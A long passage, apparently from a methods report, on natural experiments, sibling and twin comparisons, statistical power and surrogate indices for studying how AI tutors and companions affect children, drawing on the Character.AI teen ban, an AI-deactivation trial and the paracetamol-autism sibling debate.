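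Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, all from users a classifier judged likely to be teenagers. One user said that an app had helped with their mental health but was now closed to them as a minor. Others wanted companies to block sexual content without removing emotional support. Another had left a platform that asked for a face check because they feared hackers or losing their anonymity. If adults also leave for that reason, an age limit reduces companion use among people over 18, which would weaken a comparison of people just above and just below the cut-off. Researchers can use accounts like these to help decide what to measure, but teenagers who hardly noticed the ban, or were relieved by it, had less reason to write about it.

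The way a company removes a companion may also affect the results. Do and colleagues estimated that loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations. Character.AI gradually reduced teenagers' hours and gave them lists of other forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A sudden shutdown might have hurt them more, even if the companions had affected them in the same way.

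### Two weeks without AI

A randomized trial found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI, but few of them used it mainly for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants (84 percent) used AI most often for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

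Compared with the one-day group, those who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely and met people in person more often. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. In a survey two weeks after the trial, they were 0.16 SD less lonely than the other group, perhaps partly because they still reported using AI less. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. A child who starts asking an AI tutor about fractions instead of her father could similarly lose time with him, even if the tutor never acts as her friend.

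About 81 percent of the two-week group who finished the trial complied fully. If the others gained nothing, the effect of giving up AI was about 0.099 ÷ 0.81, or 0.12 SD. Compliance was high because participants received an $80 bonus for it, which no government is likely to offer for a national age limit.

The trial's main weakness is uneven dropout, which the bonus may also explain. In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, who had been promised less than $6. If those who dropped out of the one-day group were mostly the least lonely, the groups would have differed at the end even if giving up AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the difference in dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those asked to go without AI for two weeks may have expected to become more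 sociable.

The trial provides less evidence about companions than its headline result suggests. Participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded people deeply attached to a chatbot. They also knew they could have it back in two weeks. The participants were adults, whereas Character.AI's ban took companions away from teenagers without their agreement, in some cases for years.

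### Losing a companion and never having had one

The ban can show how losing a companion affects teenagers who already have one. A parent deciding whether a nine-year-old should have one needs to know how she would compare with a child who never did. The two effects can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example of loneliness scores for three groups of otherwise similar teenagers:

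| | One month after the ban | One year after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a companion | 50 | 50 |
| Still have one | 54 | 54 |
| Lost theirs in the ban | 58 | 52 |

In this example, having a companion makes teenagers 4 points lonelier than never having had one. But a month after the ban, those who lost theirs are 4 points lonelier than those who kept them, because they miss their companions. A researcher who treated the ban as the reverse of getting a companion would conclude that companions reduce loneliness by 4 points. After a year, the researcher would conclude that companions increase loneliness by 2 points. This is half the true effect, because the teenagers have not fully recovered the friendships they neglected while they had a companion.

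The Reddit studies cover the first weeks after users lose a companion, when grief is likely to be strongest, so they don't show whether companions are good or bad for teenagers over several years. Following the same teenagers for longer would help, because distress over the loss should fade, while missed practice at friendship might have lasting effects.

Researchers could better study the effects of never having had an AI companion by looking at children who were too young to have one when a limit began. If the limit works, these children will go through their early teens without having a companion or losing one. Researchers could compare them at 15 with children born a few years earlier, who could use companions in their early teens, and make the same comparison in a country without a limit. This would be difficult with Character.AI's ban, because children can turn to other chatbots, but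 more practical with a national law covering all companions.

Australia's evaluation has the right kind of sample for the equivalent study of social media, since nearly half the children had no account of their own before the law. If enforcement improves, the youngest could show what happens to children who never open one. But those who were 10 in the first survey will be only about 12 at the last one, in late 2027, so the researchers will need to keep following them through education and health records after the surveys end.

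## Sibling comparisons: what brothers and sisters can reveal

Some countries keep official records of children's siblings, school results and illnesses. Researchers can use these records to compare siblings, who usually have the same parents and home and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. If a girl uses an AI companion and her brother does not, their parents' income, or anything else that affects both children equally, cannot explain why she later becomes lonelier than he does. This is true even of influences that nobody has recorded.

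When one sibling uses an AI companion and the other does not, the children or their parents probably made that choice, so comparing the siblings removes only part of the selection problem. The comparison becomes a natural experiment when an outside event makes the siblings' exposure differ, as the arrival of cable television did in Norway.

### Paracetamol and autism in Sweden

A dispute over paracetamol illustrates the uses and limits of sibling comparisons. Several studies had found higher rates of autism among children whose mothers took this painkiller (called acetaminophen or Tylenol in the United States) during pregnancy, but the mothers may have taken it for illnesses that were themselves linked to autism. In 2024, Viktor Ahlqvist of the Karolinska Institute and his colleagues published a study of 2.48 million Swedish children in the medical journal JAMA.

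Children whose mothers had taken paracetamol during pregnancy were diagnosed with autism at a 26 percent higher rate than other children (hazard ratio 1.26). Adjusting for recorded characteristics, such as the mother's health and her use of other medicines, reduced the difference to 5 percent. When the researchers compared full siblings whose mother had taken paracetamol in one pregnancy but not the other, the difference disappeared (hazard ratio 0.98, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Ordinary adjustment had therefore removed most of the association, and the sibling comparison removed the small remainder.

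Bauer and Swan (2024), in *Response to Transmitter on Ahlqvist et al. APAP and neurodevelopment Cohort Study*, argued that the sibling comparison could have hidden a real effect. Only 7.5 percent of the Swedish pregnancies had a record of paracetamol use, while the figure was around half in other studies, including several in Sweden. If half of the mothers took it, 46 percent of the pregnancies recorded as unexposed (42.5 of every 92.5) were actually exposed. This misclassification would be a bigger problem in comparisons between siblings, because a mother who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is probably more likely than average to take it in another.

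Bauer and Swan also objected that comparing siblings removes any harm a drug causes through something the siblings share, as well as the effects of their shared background. This would matter if taking paracetamol in one pregnancy also affected the other child, which seems unlikely. The problem is more serious for studies of AI. If a girl's AI tutor led her parents to stop helping both children with homework, both children's marks might fall, and comparing them would miss that loss.

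In *Author response to SHS & AB* (2024), Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues agreed that errors can matter more in sibling comparisons. But they calculated that even misreporting by most mothers would not explain why the association disappeared. They also cited a Danish study in which 37 percent of women took paracetamol in the three months before pregnancy but only 6 percent did in the first trimester, so 7.5 percent may not be far from the truth. Their unadjusted result was also close to those of earlier studies, which would be surprising if poor records had hidden most of an effect.

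Even without the sibling comparison, the evidence for harm is weak. Ahlqvist and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the remaining 5 percent if it were linked to both paracetamol use and autism by a risk ratio of only 1.28. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* reports that a later Danish study found a hazard ratio of 1.03 in the whole population and 1.09 between siblings (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.27). Drug Topics' *Study Finds No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen Use and Autism, ADHD* (2026) reports a hazard ratio of 1.00 between siblings in Hong Kong. But both studies relied on prescriptions, so they don't fully answer the objection about unrecorded use.

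### Opposite results for older and younger siblings

A study of two million births in Taiwan revealed a different weakness. It found no association between siblings overall, but the results changed when the researchers separated families by which child had been exposed. Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) gives these hazard ratios:

| | Only the older sibling exposed | Only the younger sibling exposed |
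|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Autism | 1.75 | 0.74 |

Paracetamol is very unlikely to harm older siblings and protect younger ones. In families where only the older child was exposed, comparing exposed with unexposed children is the same as comparing older with younger children, so birth order could produce this pattern. Suppose paracetamol multiplies the rate of ADHD diagnosis by h, and being the older sibling multiplies it by b. Then:

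h × b = 1.33 and h ÷ b = 0.75

Multiplying the two equations gives h² ≈ 1.00. Paracetamol would then have no effect, and older siblings would simply be diagnosed a third more often. For autism the same calculation gives an effect of 1.14, but the margin of error runs from about 0.93 to 1.39.

In *Why Tylenol Is (Still) Fine to Take During Pregnancy*, the economist Emily Oster suggests another explanation. A mother whose first child has autism or ADHD may wonder whether paracetamol caused it and avoid the drug in her next pregnancy. Among families in which only the older child was exposed, unusually many would then have an older child with a diagnosis. Oster could not test this, and she notes that the Swedish data showed the opposite pattern, with a positive association only when the younger child was exposed. According to JAMA Pediatrics' *Maternal acetaminophen use and child neurodevelopment*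 (2026), the Taiwanese researchers decided they could not draw firm conclusions from their sibling comparison.

Parents could react to AI in the same way. If a girl's marks fall after she starts using an AI tutor, her parents may blame the tutor and forbid her younger brother to use one. If many parents do this, a researcher will find many families in which the child who used AI did worse, even if AI had no effect on marks.

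### Why one sibling uses AI and the other does not

Comparing siblings removes the effects of what they share, but it can make their remaining differences more misleading. Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012) showed in *Sibling comparison designs* that anything that affects both exposure and outcome but differs between siblings can bias a sibling comparison more than a comparison of unrelated children.

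Suppose a boy uses an AI tutor more than his brother because he finds mathematics harder. Among unrelated children, much of the variation in AI use may come from family rules and income. Between brothers those are the same, so difficulty with mathematics explains more of the difference in use. In a simple linear model:

bias between siblings = bias between unrelated children × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − u)

Here c is the correlation between siblings in the characteristic that causes the bias, and u is their correlation in AI use. Siblings have the same parental income, so c is 1 and the bias from income disappears. But if the correlation between siblings is 0.2 for difficulty with mathematics and 0.6 for AI use, the bias is (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or twice as large as among unrelated children.

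### How measurement error hides an effect

Random errors in measuring use hide more of a real effect between siblings than among unrelated children. To see why, suppose researchers put children's measured use on a scale with a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The reliability, r, is the part of the variance that comes from real differences in use, and 1 − r comes from random error. The correlation between siblings' measured use is s. If the errors in their measurements are unrelated, s comes entirely from real similarity, so the difference between two siblings has these variances:

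variance of the measured difference = 1 + 1 − 2s = 2(1 − s)

variance of the real difference = r + r − 2s = 2(r − s)

The estimate shrinks in proportion to the share of the measured variance that is real:

share of the true effect that remains = (r − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Among unrelated children, a share r of the variation in measured AI use is real, and the rest is measurement error. Subtracting one sibling's measured use from the other's removes much of the real variation but none of the error, so error makes up a larger share of what is left.

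| Reliability (r) | Sibling correlation (s) | Share remaining, unrelated children | Share remaining, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0% |

In the last row, the siblings' real use is identical and every measured difference is an error.

Measurement error can make an association shrink when siblings are compared, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that family background explained part of the association. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated sibling pairs in which the exposure caused the outcome and family background played no part. With a measurement reliability of 0.7, a sibling correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, a researcher using the usual 5 percent threshold would wrongly find evidence of family confounding about 90 percent of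 the time.

Children's own reports of AI use may be much less reliable than that. The correlation of 0.49 between preteens' reported and recorded phone use implies a reliability of about 0.24 (0.49 squared) if the errors were random. With a sibling correlation of 0.15, a sibling comparison would recover only 11 percent of the true effect.

Researchers who know r and s can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the estimate by the share that remains, but this magnifies the margin of error. They can also check whether the association shrinks as much when the measurements are better. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* made this comparison with data from Sweden, where midwives weighed the mothers, and from Denmark, where mothers reported their own weight. The association shrank similarly between siblings in both countries, so errors in reported weight probably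 did not cause the shrinkage. Researchers studying AI could run the same check by measuring chatbot use with both logs and children's reports.

### What twins reveal about screen time

Twins are the same age, which avoids the problem of comparing older with younger children. Identical twins also share all their inherited genes, which matters because genes partly explain how much children use media. In a British study, *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding underlying the association between media use*, the correlation in general media use was 0.49 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a rough heritability of 52 percent, and the study's own model estimated 49 percent. Both figures mean that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in media use between people.

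Other estimates vary widely. *Personalized Media* found a heritability of about 35 percent for entertainment screen time among British twins. For nine- and ten-year-olds in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American project, *Shared Genetic Risk in the Association of Screen Time With Psychiatric Problems* puts the heritability of screen time at 58 percent, while *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study* puts it at 16 to 18 percent. If genes that make a child use screens more also make her more anxious, comparing ordinary siblings removes only part of this genetic influence, because they share only half of those genes.

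The British study also found no sign that growing up in the same home made twins' media use more alike. If the same is true of AI use, many of the reasons for heavy use are specific to the child, and a sibling comparison would remove less selection than researchers might hope.

In the largest twin study of screens and mental health, most of the association between the two remained when twins were compared with each other. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* (Gong, Frans and colleagues, 2025) followed about 22,000 Swedish twins from age nine. At 18, those who spent more than six hours a day at weekends on games, chat and browsing had depression scores 0.30 SD higher than those who spent two hours or less. The difference was 0.26 SD within fraternal pairs and 0.24 SD within identical pairs, although the confidence interval for identical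 pairs runs from 0.05 to 0.43.

Measurement error alone could explain this small decline. Suppose reported screen time had a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 between fraternal twins and 0.5 between identical twins, which is within the range Gong and colleagues found at that age. Even if the association were entirely causal, it would shrink from 0.30 SD among all the twins to about 0.27 between fraternal twins and 0.23 between identical twins, almost exactly what they found.

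That does not prove screens caused the depression. One twin may have lost a friend at 17, become depressed and spent more time online as a result. Gong and colleagues adjusted for symptoms at 15, but that would miss anything that happened later. Following the twins over time helps a little. Within pairs, the twin who used screens heavily at 18 had depression scores 0.19 SD higher at 24.

*Is the 'Idiot's Box' Raising Idiocy?*, an earlier study of television and test scores, had a different result. It used the same American survey as the studies of television and attention problems. Children aged 5 to 18 who watched more television had lower test scores, but the link disappeared after the analysis accounted for parents' characteristics and for fixed differences between families and between children. Such differences between families and children may have caused the original link, but errors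 in reported viewing could also have hidden a small effect.

### Comparing siblings by their age when chatbots arrived

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing siblings who were different ages when chatbots arrived, since neither child chose that timing. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a girl born in early 2006 was 16 and had already learned to write essays without it. Her brother, born in early 2012, was ten. Researchers could compare their test scores at 15, which she reached in 2021 and he will reach in 2027. This comparison doesn't work for twins because they were the same age when chatbots arrived.

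The younger sibling always encounters chatbots at an earlier age, so birth order is a problem here too. *Explaining sibling differences* found that first-born children generally do better than their younger siblings on tests adjusted for age. Monfardini and See (2011), in *Birth Order and Child Outcomes*, also found worse outcomes among later-born American children, and differences in the quality time they got with their mothers did not seem to explain it. Researchers could subtract the usual gap by using earlier pairs of siblings with the same age difference, as in this invented example:

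| Birth years | Older sibling's score at 15 | Younger sibling's score at 15 | Younger minus older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 2004 | 505 | 499 | -6 |
| 2006 and 2012 | 507 | 497 | -10 |

The younger siblings in the later pairs did 4 points worse than birth order alone would predict. But the pandemic could also explain this. In spring 2020 the older children in these pairs were about 14 and the younger ones about 8, and school closures may have affected them differently. Sweden kept most schools open for children under 16, so Swedish data would reduce this problem, but it would not reduce the effects of other changes, such as the spread of short videos.

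Everyone born in 2012 was about the same age when ChatGPT arrived, so a sibling comparison includes no younger children without chatbots. To find such children, researchers still need rules or rollout dates that vary between places, as in the Norwegian study of cable television. Suppose the younger siblings did 4 points worse than expected in districts that allowed AI from the early grades, but only 1 point worse in districts that kept it out until high school. The pandemic could explain the 3-point difference only if it had affected siblings differently in the two kinds of district.

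### Shared accounts and sibling spillovers

Siblings also affect each other, which can hide an effect of AI. If a girl spends her evenings with an AI companion instead of playing with her brother, he may become lonelier too. If she becomes 4 points lonelier and he becomes 1 point lonelier, comparing them would give an effect of 3 points and miss the effect on him. Toppeta (2025) found that how well British siblings got along affected both children's skills, so such spillovers could also matter for learning.

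An older sister may teach her brother to use a chatbot, or let him use her account. If he uses her account, the log would record his conversations as hers, and he would appear not to use AI. If they share a family account, the log cannot show which of them was using it. Researchers would need to ask who was using the account, or study products that give each child a separate login, such as a school's AI tutor.

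### Which records could support a study

The registers of Sweden, Norway and Denmark are the best place to look for small effects, because they can link siblings across a whole country. The study of phone bans has already used grades and health records from Norwegian registers. But national registers don't record who uses a chatbot, so researchers would have to add usage logs or surveys, or rely on the dates when AI became available in different places.

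Sibling comparisons need large samples because few families contribute to them. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* notes that they exclude children without siblings, so the results may not apply to those children. Siblings with the same exposure also add little information. According to *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, the Swedish sibling comparison kept about 31,000 of the 2.48 million children.

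Suppose that using an AI companion makes children 0.10 SD lonelier and that measurement error halves the estimate in a sibling comparison. If the correlation between siblings' loneliness is 0.4, detecting the effect would take about 3,800 pairs in which only one child used a companion. The ABCD analysis that estimated a heritability of 58 percent had 216 pairs of identical twins. Even if only one twin in every pair used a companion, that would be enough to detect only measured differences of about 0.2 SD or larger.

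Smaller studies like ABCD can still measure things that registers don't record, such as friendship and sleep. Monfardini and See used the Child Development Supplement of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that links siblings' test scores with information on how they spend their time. Adding questions about AI tutors and companions to such surveys would be much cheaper than starting a new one.

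The Swedish twin study that Gong and colleagues used may be the most promising, because it invites all twins born in the country to take part at ages 9, 15, 18 and 24 and has linked many of them to health registers. The study would need a better measure of use at age nine, when parents answer for both children. Their answers for identical twins had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. If the correlation were 0.95, comparing twins within pairs would recover only 40 percent of the true effect, even with a measure whose reliability was 0.97. Separate chatbot logs for each twin would help, if the families agreed to share them. Twins who turned nine in 2026 were about five when ChatGPT came out, and they will reach the age-18 survey in 2035.

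## How the designs compare for AI tutors and AI companions

Sibling comparisons miss any effect AI has on both siblings. Comparisons of whole districts include such effects, but they average over many children who never use the technology. The best design therefore depends on which effect researchers want to measure and whether they are studying a tutor or a companion.

| Design | Effect it identifies | Main threat | Data needed | AI tutors | AI companions |
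|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout timing | Getting AI earlier, averaged over a school or district | Early adopters were already on a different path | Adoption dates, usage logs, scores from before and after | Good if a lottery, budget or contract sets the dates | Poor, because companions have no local launch dates |
| Regional differences | Living in a region where more schools adopt AI | Other policies in the same regions | Adoption by school and grade, comparable tests | Fair if there are many regions | Poor, because few regional policies affect companions |
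| School bans | Losing AI during school hours | Home use, and other rules that start at the same time | Exact dates, AI use at school and at home | Good for classwork, weak for homework | Poor, because children can use companions after school |
| Age limits | Losing access, or getting it later | False ages, and switching to other chatbots | True birth dates, use of all chatbots, repeated surveys | Fair if the limit covers general-purpose chatbots | Best available |
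| Sibling comparisons | A difference in use between siblings | Whatever made one sibling use AI more | Separate logs for each child, linked family records | Fair | Fair, if someone measures friendship and loneliness |

Rollout timing has the best record so far. Studies using it found no clear average effect of early television on test scores and a small worsening of students' mental health after Facebook arrived. School phone bans have given less consistent results, and Australia's age limit has so far changed social media use too little to show much about the effects of that use.

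### Why tutors are easier to study

A school that buys an AI tutor signs a dated contract, usually gives each pupil a login, and tests pupils every year whether or not anyone is studying the tutor. Researchers can often recover this information later from ordinary records.

These advantages disappear when children use free chatbots for homework at home. Nobody records when each child started, so the study of a Chinese county had to rely on pupils' memories.

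Companions have the same problem and some others. Children can download one on the day it comes out, wherever they live, and their parents may not know. Few schools or governments regularly record loneliness or friendship, and hospital records, which the Spanish broadband study used, cover only the most serious problems.

The usual lack of earlier records is the most serious problem for studies of AI companions, because it makes selection harder to detect. Researchers studying an AI tutor can check old test scores to see whether struggling pupils were the ones who took it up.

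An age limit at least has a start date, but a national limit takes effect everywhere in the country at once, leaving researchers very few places to compare.

### How many districts a study needs

Suppose an AI tutor changes its users' scores by 0.10 SD, and a district that adopts it raises the share of its pupils who use AI by 20 percentage points. The average effect across the district is then 0.02 SD. Whether a study can detect an effect this small depends mostly on how many districts it includes, and much less on how many pupils.

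This is because pupils in the same district share teachers, a curriculum and a local economy, so their scores tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike they are. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between districts:

ρ = variance between districts ÷ (variance between districts + variance within districts)

If ρ is 0.05, differences between district averages account for 5 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between pupils in the same district account for the other 95 percent. Dong and Maynard (2013), in *PowerUp!*, give a formula for the smallest effect that a study comparing whole groups can reliably detect. Without any adjustment for earlier scores, it is:

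smallest effect = 2.8 × √[ρ ÷ (P(1 − P)J) + (1 − ρ) ÷ (P(1 − P)Jn)]

J is the number of districts, n is the number of pupils in each, and P is the share of districts exposed to AI. The 2.8 reflects the usual standards of a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With 200 districts, half of them exposed, and 500 pupils in each, P(1 − P)J is 50, so the formula gives:

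2.8 × √[0.05 ÷ 50 + 0.95 ÷ 25,000] ≈ 0.09 SD

Testing ten times as many pupils in the same districts would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 0.090 to 0.089 SD, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. The 100,000 pupils in the original study provide about as much information as 3,900 independently sampled pupils would.

Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 4,070 districts, almost a third of those in the United States, and may take more. *How much do test scores vary among school districts?* (Fahle and Reardon, 2017) cites an average ρ of 0.049 for third-grade mathematics in 11 states. Its own estimates for 49 states, which give large districts more weight, average about 0.10 in mathematics and 0.09 in English for children who started kindergarten in 2000, and are higher for later cohorts.

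Earlier test scores help far more than extra pupils do, because districts with high scores one year usually have high scores the next. The table assumes that earlier scores explain 90 percent of the variation between districts and half of the variation within them.

| | Smallest effect with 200 districts | Districts needed to detect 0.02 SD |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.05, no earlier scores | 0.09 SD | 4,070 |
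| ρ = 0.10, no earlier scores | 0.13 SD | 7,980 |
| ρ = 0.05, with earlier scores | 0.03 SD | 470 |
| ρ = 0.10, with earlier scores | 0.04 SD | 850 |

The formula is for a trial in which every exposed district starts at once. In *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, Schochet (2021) calculated that staggered starting dates and the correlation between one year's results and the next year's together roughly double the number of groups a study needs. If the same were true here, the study would need about 960 districts instead of 470.

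Where each school makes its own decision, the school is the relevant group. Scores vary more between schools than between districts, and Shear, Taylor and Fahle (2026) report an average ρ of 0.194 for mathematics in *Determinants of Between-School Variation in Student Achievement*. With 100 pupils per school and equally informative earlier scores, detecting 0.02 SD would take about 1,800 schools, or 180,000 pupils, compared with 235,000 pupils in 470 districts. A ministry that staggers a launch by school therefore makes the effect easier to detect, provided schools do not choose their own dates.

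Studies of companions usually have far fewer groups to compare. Suppose 25 of the 50 American states set an age limit, researchers survey 1,000 children in each state, and only 1 percent of the variation in loneliness lies between states. Without earlier surveys, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.08 SD. If the limits cut companion use by 20 percentage points, children who stopped would have to become about 0.4 SD more or less lonely for the study to detect it. Comparing a country that sets a national limit with one other country would be a far weaker design. The New York City moratorium has the same problem, because only one district changed its rules.

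### Products change faster than children grow

Researchers can measure only the AI tutors and companions that exist at the time, as was true of television in the 1950s, so an estimate for a 2025 chatbot may not apply to a 2030 one. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms moves too slowly to hold technology companies to account.

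A staggered rollout is also harder to interpret when the product changes over time. Schochet's calculations, like most analyses of this kind, assume that every exposed group gets the same version of the treatment. Suppose one district adopts an AI tutor in 2026 and another in 2029. If pupils in the first district are further behind in 2030, the harm may have built up over the years, or the 2026 version may have been worse.

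Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing the districts' first years with the tutor. If the first district to adopt it lost 0.04 SD in its first year and the second lost only 0.01 SD, length of use cannot explain the difference. The product may have improved, or teachers may have learned from other districts' mistakes. Records of which version pupils used would help distinguish the two.

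Findings about a feature should stay useful longer than findings about a brand. For example, the Turkish trial found that hints did less harm than answers, and this could apply to any future tutor that gives answers on request. For companions, researchers could record whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, speaks aloud or sends the first message. Findings about what a chatbot replaces should also last, because losing an hour of sleep has much the same effect whichever company's product caused it.

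### Predicting adult outcomes from early ones

The other timing problem is that adult outcomes take decades to appear. A child who was eight in 2025 will turn 30 in 2047, long after parents and ministries have had to decide. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict long-term effects from early measures, called surrogates.

The method combines two sets of data. A trial or natural experiment shows how the technology affects the early measures. A separate set of records, from people who are already adults, shows how those measures predict the adult outcome. In the simplest version, researchers multiply the two and add up the results:

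predicted adult effect = sum of (effect on each early measure × link between that measure and the adult outcome)

Suppose that, in older records, adults earned 8 percent more for each extra SD in mathematics at age 15, and 6 percent more for each extra SD in social skills. If an AI tutor raises mathematics scores by 0.10 SD but lowers social skills by 0.05 SD, the predicted gain in adult earnings is 0.10 × 8 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.5 percent.

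Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where the true long-term effect was known. Over nine years, the programme raised participants' average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. An estimate based only on employment in the first six quarters would have been 11.7 points, because the effect later faded. The surrogate index predicted 6.1 points from the same six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using data from three other places in California to estimate how such records relate to long-term employment. With only one quarter of data, it predicted 1.1 points, so the early measures must cover a long enough period.

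The prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is that the trial or natural experiment is sound. The second, called surrogacy, is that the early measures capture every route by which the technology affects the adult outcome. Athey and colleagues note that smaller classes may raise earnings through skills that tests do not measure. Similarly, an AI companion could change how a teenager handles arguments without changing anything in her school records.

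Surrogacy also fails when a technology improves a measure without improving the outcome it used to predict. Athey and colleagues compare this to a clickbait advertisement, which gets more clicks but no more sales. Homework marks could fail in the same way. In the Chinese county, an index based on homework would have predicted that AI helped pupils, even though their exam scores fell.

The third assumption, comparability, is that early measures have the same link to adult success for today's children as for the people in the older records. AI could change this link even if researchers measure everything correctly. Suppose that, by the time these children are adults, AI does much of the mathematical work that employers used to pay people to do, and the link between mathematics and earnings falls from 8 percent to 2 percent. The effect in the earlier example would then be 0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 6,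 a loss of 0.1 percent instead of the predicted gain.

In Riverside, a test rejected comparability even though the programme and comparison areas were in the same state and studied over the same period. The discrepancy was only about one percentage point, so the prediction was still good. But without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Children born in 2017 will enter a labour market that may differ from their parents' far more than Riverside differed from Los Angeles.

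Hidden characteristics can also distort the link. If confident children have more friends and later earn more, friendship will seem to raise earnings even if it does not. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases like this.

Researchers can check the link in stages instead of waiting until 2047. For example, they could see whether test scores at 12 still predict exam results and first jobs at 18 among children who grew up with AI. If the link has already weakened by 18, they would have little reason to trust a prediction for age 30. If it still holds, they would have more reason to trust the prediction, but the link could weaken later.

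### Getting usage data from AI companies

Researchers need to know how much a rule or rollout changed children's use of AI, and the companies have the best records. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes researchers who complain that companies release only the figures they want people to see. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes a wider trend of platforms reducing researchers' access, charging for it or removing it.

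Some researchers have private agreements with AI companies. The campaign group Center for Humane Technology points out that these are temporary, depend on personal contacts and may discourage researchers from publishing unflattering results. (The group is not neutral, since it advised the lawyers of a family suing over the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months.) The center suggests a system like Sentinel, which American regulators use to monitor drug safety. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their confidential records, and researchers send them questions and receive only the answers.

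Natural experiments need much less private information than studies of individual conversations. To evaluate an age limit, researchers could start with average weekly minutes of use by month of birth and region, before and after the limit took effect. The company wouldn't have to share any conversations. The ages in the data would have to be accurate, however, and *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports that online services can often identify child users but claim they can't and take no action.

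Users can also donate their own records. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, urged AI companies to build tools for this. People who donate probably differ from those who don't, but this matters less in a natural experiment than in a survey. If the same kinds of children donate in districts with and without a new tutor, the comparison still gives the effect for those children. A comparison of places with and without a ban would fail if children who broke the ban didn't donate their records.

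A third option is for researchers to run a companion chatbot themselves. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) combined surveys with logs of people's conversations with one, and found that companionship could develop quickly even in a study. But participants' early reactions largely mirrored their experiences with companions they already had. Also, no research team is likely to run a competitive product for ten years.

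Governments can require companies to provide information. Australia's eSafety has ordered Character.AI and three other AI companion companies to explain in detail how they protect children, though this does not give researchers usage records. In Virginia, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that a lack of public data delayed action on social media and calls for legislation to address the same lack of data on chatbots.

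### A study protocol

Suppose a group of American states lets 500 districts replace their mathematics software with an AI tutor when their software contracts end. Half the contracts end in autumn 2027 and the other half in autumn 2031. If the districts signed those contracts before anyone proposed the tutor, the dates should have little to do with how their pupils are doing now. Researchers could follow children who are eight in spring 2027 and ask how getting the tutor at eight instead of 12 affects them.

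The baseline has to be complete before the first districts start. Researchers would collect each child's test results, along with several years of earlier district scores to check for parallel trends. They would also survey a sample of children in both groups about friendship, loneliness, sleep and how they spend their afternoons. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that "screen time" groups together activities that may have different effects, so the survey should ask separately about AI for schoolwork, conversation and emotional support. It should also identify siblings so that researchers can compare them later.

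Each child would have a separate login for the tutor. The logs would record the dates and minutes of use, the product version, and whether the child asked for an answer or an explanation. Because children also use other chatbots, researchers would ask a random tenth of families for permission to record chatbot use on their children's phones and laptops. Researchers would get each child's age from school records, not from the accounts.

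The researchers would publish their analysis plan before the spring 2028 results arrive. In it, they would name the mathematics score at 12 as the one main outcome for the tutor and state the smallest effect that would matter to a ministry. They would commit to using the district as the unit of comparison and to keeping children in their 2027 district's group even if they move, since some families may move to get the tutor or avoid it. They would also report the first year separately, because it may be unusual, as the first year of American phone bans was.

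Researchers cannot use the contract dates to study the effects of companions, because the dates do not change which children have one. They need an age limit instead. Suppose some of the states bar children under 16 from AI companions from 2029. Researchers would add children aged 11 and 14 in 2027 and interview each group at 16. The oldest group would turn 16 as the limit began, while the middle group would have spent three years under it and the youngest six. The same interviews in states without a limit would show how much teenagers' loneliness was changing for other reasons. With so few states, researchers could detect only large effects, so they should agree on the questions with teams in other countries and combine the results.

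The outcomes for the youngest group would be:

| Age | Year | Learning | Relationships and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2027, before the launch | Mathematics and reading tests | Friendship, loneliness, sleep |
| 9 | 2028 | The same tests, as first-year results | The same survey |
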